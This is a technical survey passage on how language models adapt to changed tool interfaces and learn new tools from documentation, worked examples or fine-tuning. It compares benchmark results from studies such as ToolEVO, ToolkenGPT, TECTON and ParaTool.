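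For each training question, ToolEVO builds a tree of attempts in which each branch is a different next step. To decide where to explore, a program starts at the root and repeatedly picks the step $a$ from the current state $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+1.25\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average reward of the attempts that went through that step, counting 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. $P$ is the probability the model gave to the step, and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours steps the program has rarely tried.

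After an error, the model writes down what went wrong and tries again. Once a new call works, the model can add a description of the new tool to its own prompt. Chen and colleagues built 20 trees per question and kept up to four successful attempts, for a total of about 30,000 per model.

In one case, the model needed the percentage change in a coffee price from 189.70 to 189.35. It called PythonInterpreter and got an error message that named Execute_Python_Script as the replacement. The model called the replacement, got −0.18, and added a description of the tool to its prompt for later steps.

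These are the average scores in percent. "Change 1" is the version that ToolEVO explored in training, and "Change 2" was new to every model.

| Model | Easy: old tools | Change 1 | Change 2 | Hard: old tools | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 14.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4 | 57.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 31.1 | 21.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 54.8 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
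| GPT-4o-mini | 49.7 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 36.2 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 35.0 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.4 | 52.4 | 43.1 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 60.7 | 54.1 | 41.1 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Static-SFT | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 28.3 |
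| Qwen2-7B, prompted | 48.2 | 41.5 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, Static-SFT | 68.8 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 30.8 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 27.7 |

Static fine-tuning almost doubled Llama-3-8B's score on easy questions with the old tools, but that score then fell by 50 points under Change 2, while ToolEVO's fell by only 5. With changed tools, static training mostly lost its advantage, but the statically trained models still beat their prompted counterparts in seven of the eight comparisons.

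The smaller drops for commercial models are less certain. On easy questions with Change 1, nearly all their scores for individual datasets are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 questions per dataset. With 175 questions in total, the standard error is almost 4 points, so Claude's drop from 65.2% to 63.5% could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately on Llama 3 models. New parameters hurt performance more than new names, perhaps because a model can easily miss a small change when the name is still familiar. Even adding a symbol to a name, as in Load@DB, caused problems. Changing the response format had little effect on easy questions and a moderate effect on hard ones.

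ToolEVO itself depends on in-context learning. When Llama-3-8B could not add new descriptions to its prompt, its score on easy questions with Change 2 fell from 61.6% to 55.4%. Without reflection on ordinary call errors, the score fell to 41.7%. Fine-tuning taught the model a general way to recover, but the model still learned the details of each new tool from the prompt and the error messages.

The experiment doesn't show that ToolEVO beats an up-to-date prompt, because no model received one. ToolEVO's results also depend on helpful error messages. If a server returned only "unknown function", the model would have to guess the new name, and ToolEVO might do much worse.

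### Why a model repeats an outdated call

Chen and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from each of four models under Change 2. The statically trained Llama-3-8B kept repeating an outdated call in 78% of its wrong answers, compared with 2% for ToolEVO and 6% for both GPT-4o-mini and the large Llama model. They didn't examine the prompted Llama-3-8B, so part of the difference from the larger models could come from size.

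Training on fixed calls can cause this repetition by making the old name extremely probable. Suppose an error message multiplies the odds of the new name by 1,000. If a model initially favours the old name by 10 to 1, the message changes that to 100 to 1 in favour of the new name. If fine-tuning has raised the preference for the old name to 100,000 to 1, the odds after the message are

$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}000}=100$$

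to 1 in favour of the old name. Under greedy decoding, the model makes the same failed call again. (The numbers are invented, but Static-SFT did train Llama-3-8B on 35,830 attempts, eight times over, with no changed tools in any of them.)

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, that static training makes a model rely too much on the prompt. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because the old names were in both the training data and the prompt.

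Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, did separate them by putting the new names in the prompt. They tested agents, meaning models that complete tasks through a series of actions, in 16 simulated environments. They replaced the action names with related words or with meaningless symbols, and kept the descriptions of what each action does. These are some of the scores, with Qwen3-8B shown before and after fine-tuning on successful action sequences:

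| Environment | Model | Original names | Related words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Qwen3-8B, before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Household tasks | Qwen3-8B, after | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Science experiments | Qwen3-8B, before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| Science experiments | Qwen3-8B, after | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| Online shopping | Qwen3-8B, before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Online shopping | Qwen3-8B, after | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

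On household tasks with renamed actions, the fine-tuned model did worse than it had before training, even though its prompt was correct. One trained agent kept writing "go to" after the action had become "navigate to", despite repeated error messages. Untrained agents almost never used the old names. This is good evidence that what a model learns in fine-tuning can override its current instructions. But Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its gain on shopping tasks, so this doesn't always happen.

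Gu and colleagues also gave agents both names for every action and measured which they used more. If an agent uses the original name $n_o$ times on a task and the new one $n_s$ times, the ratio is $(n_o+1)/(n_s+1)$, and the preference index is the geometric mean of this ratio over all tasks. A value of 1 means no preference, and higher values favor the original names. On science experiments, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's index from 0.53 to 2.65. AgentLM-13B, an older fine-tuned model, reached 15.5 on household tasks.

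The index misses some failures. AgentLM-13B had an index of 1.00 on shopping, but its score there fell from 61.2% to 4.4% when only the new related words were available. An index of 1 can also occur when an agent makes few valid calls under either name.

More guidance during training may help agents handle changed tools. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 13 tools, then regrouped the tools into five. For example, `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Agents trained with one-line tool descriptions did much worse after this change, even with updated descriptions. Agents trained with richer descriptions and a list of the valid tools at each step coped better. Adding that guidance only after training helped less.

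### Forgetting the other tools

Retraining on the new calls avoids this conflict, but it can erase other skills. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models with 125 million to 13 billion weights on one arithmetic operation after another. The basic test covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The advanced test added greatest common divisors, least common multiples and prime factors, and used more varied wording and numbers.

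One set of models learned to write the answer directly, and another learned to write a call such as ADD(23, 35) for a program to run. The researchers measured forgetting as the relative drop from an operation's best earlier accuracy, averaged over all operations except the last. If addition falls from 80% to 60%, forgetting is 25%. In some runs they mixed in a small stock of earlier examples, a method called replay. These are the results in percent for the largest model:

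| Test | Method | Accuracy just after learning each operation | Final accuracy on all | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Direct answers | 95.3 | 28.4 | 98.1 |
| Basic | Tool calls | 100.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Basic | Direct answers, replay | 94.9 | 89.8 | 12.4 |
| Basic | Tool calls, replay | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Advanced | Direct answers | 47.2 | 32.5 | 39.5 |
| Advanced | Tool calls | 99.0 | 33.2 | 78.4 |
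| Advanced | Direct answers, replay | 44.2 | 42.4 | 11.8 |
| Advanced | Tool calls, replay | 98.9 | 97.7 | 0.5 |

Without replay, the model learned each basic tool perfectly and then forgot it. Its final accuracy of 25% is what it would score if it could use only the last of the four tools. The smallest model also forgot everything, so size didn't help. Replay fixed the problem with only 64 stored examples per operation, compared with the 8,000 used to train each basic operation.

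Huang and colleagues added new tools but never changed an old one. With the invented calculator, it would help if the model forgot the old DIVIDE format, as long as it still remembered ADD. Developers could use replay to protect ADD, but they would have to remove the old DIVIDE calls from the stored examples, or the model would relearn the outdated format.

### What a model can infer from new information

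Prompting and fine-tuning also differ in how flexibly a model can use what it is given. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put training documents containing invented facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same documents.

In one test, the documents named fictional celebrities before describing them, for example as the director of a film. The questions gave the description and asked for the name. The model answered almost perfectly when the documents were in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on them. Prompting also worked much better than fine-tuning when the model had to combine statements, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

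The team largely closed this gap by having a model write out rephrasings of the training documents and inferences from them, then fine-tuning on those as well. In many cases this worked better than the prompt. For the calculator, it would mean training on the new documentation along with many statements and calls that follow from it.

The most relevant test for mathematics used an invented procedure similar to taking a derivative. It turns $35^x$ into $x^{35}$ and $\sin x$ into $\text{meep}(x)$. For a product $u\times v$, the result is $v\times u$ plus the product of the transformed parts, so

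$$35^x\sin x \;\to\; (\sin x)\,35^x + x^{35}\,\text{meep}(x).$$

The test used combinations of functions that weren't among the examples. Prompting generally worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but its scores changed little as the number grew, while fine-tuning steadily improved. However, the scores measured how much the output's text overlapped with the right answer, so a nearly correct formula could score well.

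These results suggest that a model can apply a short description of a changed tool more flexibly from the prompt than after fine-tuning on the same text. But the evidence is indirect, because Lampinen and colleagues didn't test tools, and their facts were new, so the model had no strong old habit to overcome. Gu's household agents show that a model can follow such a habit despite a correct prompt. Lampinen's main tests also used a single model, and a smaller version of it did worse from the prompt than after fine-tuning on some tasks.

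### Current agents and changed interfaces

Many current agents get their tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs, called servers. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 modify 123 MCP servers over several rounds, for example by adding tools or rewriting descriptions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with up-to-date descriptions, and another model graded their attempts from 1 to 10.

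| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Adding tools, merging them and rewriting their descriptions hurt performance most, while removing tools or parameters had little effect. In one case, a train-ticket tool accepted either a city's name or a station code, and its new description mentioned that another tool could look up the codes. The agent used that tool, searched only one pair of stations and missed the other trains.

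The agents had no record of the earlier versions, so the drops that Liu and colleagues describe as a failure to adapt may simply mean that the modified tools are harder to use. The team's test on real servers supports this reading. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with older ones, and there would be no reason to expect newer versions to do better if change itself were the problem. *MCPEvol-Bench* doesn't cover agents that keep notes about a tool from one task to the next. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists adaptation as untested when an agent's memory and learned habits still reflect the old interface.

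Checking calls before they run can recover much of the lost accuracy without retraining. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested this after renaming parameters, adding outdated examples to descriptions and inserting irrelevant tools. A program compared each call from Qwen3.5-9B with the current format and sent the model a list of any errors. On 200 single-request problems, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, just asking the model again raised accuracy from 59.0% to 61.0%, so most of the gain came from the specific error messages. In a test on dialogues, the irrelevant tools did more damage than the changes to descriptions or parameters.

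### Three separate costs

Retraining takes a lot of computation up front. ToolEVO built 20 search trees for each of about 12,000 training questions before any fine-tuning began. Huang's largest model took about 12 hours on four graphics processors to learn the basic operations, and replay roughly doubled the time. Developers may have to retrain often. In the MCP servers that Liu and colleagues tracked, later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

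Documentation in the prompt costs almost nothing to change, but the model has to process it at every request. If retraining costs $C$ and the documentation adds $d$ tokens per request at a price of $c$ per token, retraining becomes cheaper after

$$n=\frac{C}{d\,c}$$

requests. Suppose retraining costs $200 and a million tokens cost $1. The calculator's 40 or so tokens of instructions would then justify retraining only after 5 million requests. The tasks in *MCPEvol-Bench* involve about 26 tools each. At 150 tokens per description, that is 3,900 tokens, and retraining pays off after about 51,000 requests. Reusing stored computation for the fixed text raises the number, and another change to the tools restarts the count.

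Checking and repairing calls takes extra tokens and time only when a call fails the check. In the test on single requests, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that repairs increased token use by 47% and the average response time by about 3.5 seconds.

A third problem is silent errors, which can occur whether the model's outdated information is in its prompt or its weights. The check catches QUOTIENT with a missing number but not QUOTIENT(84, 12), which has the right format. In Chattopadhyay's tests, 11 of the 84 wrong calls on single requests and 22 of the 85 on dialogues passed the check. Agents are also unlikely to notice such errors themselves. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a finding by Kraishan that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

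A tool call that does the wrong thing without reporting an error can do more harm than a wrong calculation. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two versions of GitHub's MCP server that both accept a request to create a code repository with only a name. Version 1.3 makes the repository public, while version 1.4 makes it private. If an agent writes the call for version 1.4 but the system has reverted to version 1.3, the agent publishes code that should have stayed private. Including `private:true` in the call gave the intended result in both versions. Some other changes don't alter the tool's description, so neither retraining on the current documentation nor putting it in the prompt would reveal them.

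## Learning new tools from documentation, examples or training

A model using a new tool has to learn when to call it and how to write the call, though it has no outdated habits to overcome. Developers can describe the tool in the prompt, include worked calls there, or train the model on calls. Each method can leave out something the model needs.

### One function in three forms

Suppose a developer gives a model a function for modular inverses. The inverse of 3 modulo 11 is the number from 1 to 10 whose product with 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. That number is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12. Some numbers have no inverse. For example, 4 has no inverse modulo 6, because multiples of 4 leave a remainder of 0, 2 or 4 rather than 1 when divided by 6.

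The documentation might read:

```
MODINV(modulus, value) returns the inverse of value modulo
modulus, or 0 if there is none.
```

This gives the order of the arguments and the meaning of 0. But suppose the function also requires quotation marks around its numbers, as some tools do so that they can handle very long ones. The documentation doesn't mention this, or what kinds of problems the function can solve. A worked call shows both:

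```
Problem: A dial has positions 0 to 10 and starts at 0. Each press
moves it forward by 3. How many presses does it take to reach 1?
Call: MODINV("11", "3")
Result: "4"
```

The worked call doesn't show what happens when there is no inverse, and it shows the order of the arguments only indirectly. The result of 4 implies that the modulus comes first, because the inverse of 11 modulo 3 is 2. With `MODINV("5", "3")`, the result is 2 whichever number is the modulus, so the model would have to work out the order from the problem.

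Training data could consist of hundreds of solutions with the calls marked:

```
The dial reaches 1 after [MODINV("11", "3")] 4 presses.
The inverse of 5 modulo 12 is [MODINV("12", "5")] 5.
```

A model trained to use a tool may not need documentation or examples in the prompt. But if every number in the training data has an inverse, the data never shows the tool returning 0 for a number without one, and the model may report 0 as the answer. Fixing this gap would take new data and more training, whereas the developer could fix documentation by adding a sentence.

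### A calculator in the prompt

In 2023, a popular way to teach a model to use a tool was to put worked examples of tool calls in the prompt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) found that these examples helped little compared with fair baselines. Without training any models, the team gave GPT-3 and three Google models prompts with three, five or seven worked examples. They provided a calculator for two benchmarks, GSM8K and DROP, the second of which asks questions about short passages. In some prompts, the model called the calculator as it wrote its solution. In others, it wrote a solution first and then used the calculator to check it.

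One main baseline without tools used an ordinary chain of thought. The other kept the calculator prompt but turned the calculator off, so the model had to write the results itself. The second separates the benefit of the calculator from any benefit of writing solutions in that format.

Across 342 experiments, some with a calculator and others with a search engine, tools brought no overall improvement. A calculator method had the highest average score for three of the four models on GSM8K, but a baseline scored highest for all four on DROP. The calculator also increased the average number of prompt tokens GPT-3 processed per problem, from 1,418 without it to 3,453 with calls during the solution and 7,548 with checking afterwards.

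In a sample of errors from the calculation tests, about 80% came from giving the calculator the wrong input, which a calculator can't correct. Wei and colleagues had also gained little when they redid PaLM's arithmetic with a calculator.

Small gains could have gone unnoticed, because each condition had one run on 250 or 500 problems. GSM8K also uses mostly small numbers, so there is little need for a calculator. Jacovi and colleagues found no greater benefit on the problems with larger numbers, but Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, made the arithmetic much harder by increasing the numbers in 568 GSM8K problems. They tested LLaMA-33B, a base model from Meta. It solved 18% with ordinary worked examples and 32% when the examples included calculator calls. Examples can therefore teach a model to use a calculator, and the benefit is large when arithmetic is the main obstacle.

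In a later summary, *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*, Jacovi (2024) described training as more promising and named GPT-4 and Gemini as models already trained to use tools. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to current models.

### Training the choice of tool

ToolkenGPT trains one new token for each tool and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. To choose the next token, a model multiplies a vector $h$, which represents the text so far, by a matrix $W_\nu$ with one row for every token it knows. Hao and colleagues add a matrix $W_\tau$ with one row per tool:

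$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big([W_\nu;\,W_\tau]\,h\big).$$

Training changes only the rows of $W_\tau$. For example, the token for MODINV might be the most probable next token after "The dial reaches 1 after". A program would then pause the solution and show the model a separate prompt with worked calls to MODINV, so that it could fill in the arguments. The trained token determines when to call the tool, and the worked calls show how to format the arguments.

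The main mathematical test, FuncQA, has 13 functions, including powers, square roots and least common multiples. Hao and colleagues trained the tokens on 611 synthetic questions that each need one function. They compared ToolkenGPT with ReAct, a prompting method that mixes written reasoning with tool calls. The ReAct prompt listed all the functions and had four worked examples. These are the scores for LLaMA-33B in percent:

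| Method | GSM8K-XL (4 functions) | FuncQA, one step | FuncQA, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no tools | 18 | 20 | 3 |
| ReAct | 32 | 57 | 6 |
| ToolkenGPT | 33 | 73 | 15 |

With four functions, training made no clear difference. With 13, ToolkenGPT solved about ten more one-step problems and six more of the others. (The scores fit 60 one-step and 68 multi-step problems, although the paper gives these two numbers the other way round.)

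The four ReAct examples contained only five calls, so they demonstrated at most five of the 13 functions. To measure the effect of this gap, Hao and colleagues let the ReAct model choose a function and then gave it examples of calls to that function. Its one-step score rose only from 57% to 60%. Most of ToolkenGPT's advantage therefore came from better decisions about which function to call and when. A prompt with one example call for each function might also have improved those decisions, but the team didn't test one.

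They also compared ToolkenGPT with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. With the smaller LLaMA-7B model, LoRA scored 62% on one-step problems and ToolkenGPT scored 55%, a difference of about four problems. LoRA took 40 minutes on eight data-centre processors, while ToolkenGPT took two minutes on one consumer graphics card.

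Alazraki and Rei (2025), in *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, noticed that when a model with trained tool tokens chooses the wrong function, the right one often has only a slightly lower probability. Their method, TECTON, collects several candidate functions before choosing one. At each position in a line of the solution, it takes any tool tokens among the five most probable tokens. The model fills in the arguments, and a Python program runs the calls and discards those that fail.

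TECTON then turns off the trained tokens and lets the original model decide. For the dial, the model might be given 4 as the result of the inverse function and 1 as the greatest common divisor of 11 and 3. In the Score version, it picks from a lettered list of up to four candidates. In the Generate version, it receives the candidates as hints, along with worked examples of those functions, and continues the solution.

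The lettered list caused a problem because the model, Llama-3-8B, favoured certain letters whatever the options were. Alazraki and Rei measured this bias by shuffling the options and averaging the probability $B_i$ that the model gave to each letter. With $n$ options, they correct the probability $p_i$ of letter $i$ to

$$\hat p_i = p_i + \frac{1}{n} - B_i.$$

Suppose a model choosing between options A and B gives A an average probability of 0.7 after shuffling. If it gives A 0.6 on a new problem, the corrected values are $0.6+0.5-0.7=0.4$ for A and $0.4+0.5-0.3=0.6$ for B, so the corrected answer is B. Without the correction, the Score version's accuracy on multi-step problems fell from 17.6% to 8.8%.

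These are the main results in percent. The last three benchmarks contain word problems from sources that were not in the training data, with the numbers enlarged.

| Benchmark | Worked examples, no tools | ToolkenGPT | TECTON, Score | TECTON, Generate | Generate without its examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuncQA, one step | 25.0 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 58.3 |
| FuncQA, several steps | 5.9 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 13.2 |
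| GSM8K-XL | 37.3 | 48.4 | 50.7 | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| ASDiv-XL | 40.6 | 45.3 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| MAWPS-XL | 58.7 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| SVAMP-XL | 51.9 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 66.7 | 62.9 |

The Generate version doubled ToolkenGPT's score on multi-step FuncQA problems, but only from seven correct answers to 14. Its average gain of 8.5 points on the three unfamiliar benchmarks is better evidence. The last column shows that worked examples still added 2.3 to 11.7 points after training.

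TECTON uses more computation than ToolkenGPT, and Alazraki and Rei didn't compare it with a vote over several ToolkenGPT solutions. They also didn't test Llama with the functions described in its prompt. Their results support considering several tools before choosing one, but they don't show that trained tokens work better than a good prompt.

### What examples add to documentation

Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, tested whether a model needs examples of tool calls. They gave ChatGPT, without further training, nine tools for solving mathematical problems about tables, such as a column lookup and a program generator. It scored 84.1% with neither documentation nor examples and 92.7% with documentation alone. Its score with both documentation and 16 examples was about the same as with documentation alone.

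The team then renamed 200 commands for Google's cloud service so that the model couldn't know them from training, and wrote 50 questions that each needed at least two commands. They scored the model's commands with F1, which combines precision and recall. ChatGPT scored 0.13 with neither examples nor documentation, 0.19 with the best set of examples and 0.45 with documentation. With both, it scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

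One question required the option `--port`, which the examples didn't cover. The model instead wrote `-P`, an option from a familiar Linux command. It got the option right when it had the documentation. A few examples can't cover 200 commands, so this test strongly favours documentation. The result is weaker evidence for a case like MODINV, where one example covers most of what the model needs.

Examples mattered more in a recent test of a small model. Kumar (2026), in *Meta-Tool*, used Llama-3.2-3B on four benchmarks with 50 tasks each, none of them mathematical. Gorilla tests calls to software libraries, Spider 2.0 tests database queries, WebArena tests web navigation and InterCode tests Linux commands. These are the success rates in percent:

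| Prompt | Gorilla | Spider 2.0 | WebArena | InterCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Documentation only | 2 | 24 | 26 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Five examples only | 34 | 62 | 28 | 44 | 42.0 |
| Both | 38 | 64 | 32 | 54 | 47.0 |

Kumar reports that examples add 21.5 points to a prompt that already has documentation, and documentation adds 5.0 points to a prompt that already has examples. Examples add 38.5 points to an empty prompt and documentation adds 22.0, so the two provide much of the same information. The 5-point gain is ten tasks out of 200, which could be chance.

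Examples made the most difference on Spider 2.0 and Gorilla. Gorilla has a strict scoring rule for the format of a call. When Kumar put formatting mistakes in two of the five examples, the score fell from 38% to 14% on Gorilla, but only from 54% to 52% on InterCode. All the remaining failures on Gorilla were format errors. As with boxed answers on GSM8K, the examples helped largely by showing the expected output format.

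The experiment also tested storing this information in weights. Kumar trained a separate network with 228 million weights to read the documentation and examples and generate LoRA matrices for the model. With the same prompt, turning these matrices on or off did not change the success rate on any of the four benchmarks.

Kumar concludes from the identical scores that the prompt already contains everything the matrices could add. But a change in weights would normally alter at least a few results. Even switching prefix caching on or off changed many outputs in Verma's tests. The identical scores could mean that the matrices had almost no effect, or even that the software didn't apply them. Comparing the outputs word for word would help rule this out.

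### Working out a tool from its calls

Sometimes there is no documentation. Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, tested whether models could work out what functions do from successful calls to them. The tasks involved office work, online retail and customer records, not mathematics. The team trained nothing. They put the calls in the prompt, had a model write new documentation from them, or combined the two. These are the success rates in percent with five calls per function:

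| Benchmark | Model | Calls | Generated documentation | Generated documentation and calls | Original documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench (retail) | o3-mini | 48.5 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 78.6 |
| τ-Bench (retail) | GPT-4o | 54.6 | 27.7 | 58.2 | 86.3 |
| CRMArena (customer records) | o3-mini | 69.2 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 72.1 |
| CRMArena (customer records) | GPT-4o | 66.3 | 8.2 | 54.1 | 84.5 |
| WorkBench (office) | o3-mini | 41.5 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 24.2 |
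| WorkBench (office) | GPT-4o | 17.8 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 17.3 |

The original documentation was clearly best on the first two benchmarks, but on WorkBench, o3-mini did better with calls. Patel and colleagues note that each benchmark's tasks repeat a few formats, so the model could have reused a call from a similar task without understanding the function.

Most of the difficulty was in filling in the arguments. In τ-Bench, an order number has to start with "#". If the sign is missing, the tool returns "Order not found", which doesn't identify the problem. The generated documentation never mentioned the rule. In two of three runs, guidelines that a model wrote from its own practice attempts advised removing the sign. When the researchers added the correct rule to these guidelines, success rose from 10% to 49%.

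Successful calls contain the "#", so a model can copy it without knowing it is required. This probably explains much of why successful calls helped more than generated documentation in τ-Bench. A model could copy the quotation marks in `MODINV("11", "3")` in the same way. The documentation could also state either rule in one sentence, so examples help most when the documentation is incomplete.

More example calls didn't make the rules clearer. With larger sets, the generated documentation more often described optional time limits as required, probably because so many calls included them. Even a thousand MODINV calls could leave the meaning of 0 unknown if every number in them had an inverse. Longer prompts also caused problems. On τ-Bench, o3-mini's success rate fell from 48.5% with five calls per function to 12.9% with 15, and prompts with 25 exceeded its context limit.

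Current advice to developers follows a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* recommends putting descriptions ahead of examples. Anthropic's *Define tools* also puts detailed descriptions first, but suggests adding examples for tools with complex inputs or strict formats. *Advanced tool use* reports that examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in an internal test, but gives no details of the test. It says examples are likely to help little with simple tools that have one parameter.

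### Hundreds or thousands of tools

A prompt can easily describe MODINV and a dozen other functions, but not every tool in a large collection. Hao and colleagues used a database with 234 kinds of query, each treated as a tool. LLaMA-13B's limit of 2,048 tokens left room for descriptions and examples of only about 30 tools, and accuracy dropped sharply when there were more. ToolkenGPT did much better, but it needed training data for every tool. In a test with 30 tools, its accuracy was 56% with ten training examples per tool and 95% with 40.

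Current models can process far more text, but the prompt still grows with the number of tools. At 150 tokens per description, 2,000 tools would add 300,000 tokens to every request. Five worked calls of 100 tokens for each tool would add another million.

One solution is to search for the relevant tools and describe only those. Hsieh and colleagues did this for their 200 commands by comparing the words in each question with those in the documentation. But the dial problem contains neither "inverse" nor "modulo", so such a search could easily miss MODINV, and the model would then never see the tool's documentation, however good it was.

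Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, removed the documentation and examples from the prompt altogether. They trained a separate set of LoRA matrices $\Delta\theta_i$ for each tool $i$, using an average of 75 examples per tool on their main benchmark. A small gating network, also trained, reads the request and gives each candidate tool a weight $\alpha_i$. The model then runs with the combined change

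$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

added to its original weights. For the dial, the gating network might give MODINV a weight of 0.8 and two similar functions 0.1 each. This way, the model can still write the right call when the network isn't certain which tool it needs. In a last stage, the team trained the matrices together in such mixtures. The prompt contains only the request and the results of earlier steps.

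The main benchmark, Stable ToolBench, has 2,098 tools and 765 tasks. These are the average shares of completed tasks in percent:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| Documentation and examples in the prompt | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| One set of LoRA matrices for all tools | 35.2 | 39.3 |
| ParaTool | 69.6 | 76.0 |

ParaTool beat the best prompt by 3.9 and 9.0 points and used about 92% less computation per task, not counting training. The prompts were a strong baseline because Yu and colleagues tried between 0 and 40 examples per tool, and adding examples helped only up to a point. A single set of matrices for all the tools did much worse than documentation, so training alone wasn't enough.

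On a second benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, ParaTool raised Llama's average score on requests from real users from 71.4% to 76.2%. This average gives equal weight to three categories, two of which appear, judging by the scores, to have only 16 and 24 problems. In the third, which has more than 1,000, Llama's score rose from 73.9% to 78.0% and Qwen's from 77.9% to 79.0%. The team tuned one setting of the gating network separately for each category, which would exaggerate the gains if they used the test problems for tuning.

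ParaTool can't use a new tool until someone has trained matrices for it, while a prompted model can try MODINV as soon as its documentation exists. Yu and colleagues also warn that the gating network may confuse tools with similar functions, and they give no separate results for mathematical tools. For the 13 functions in FuncQA, a line of documentation and a worked call for each would take roughly 1,000 tokens, so moving this information into weights would save little. The savings are much larger with thousands of tools in regular use, so the training is easier to justify.
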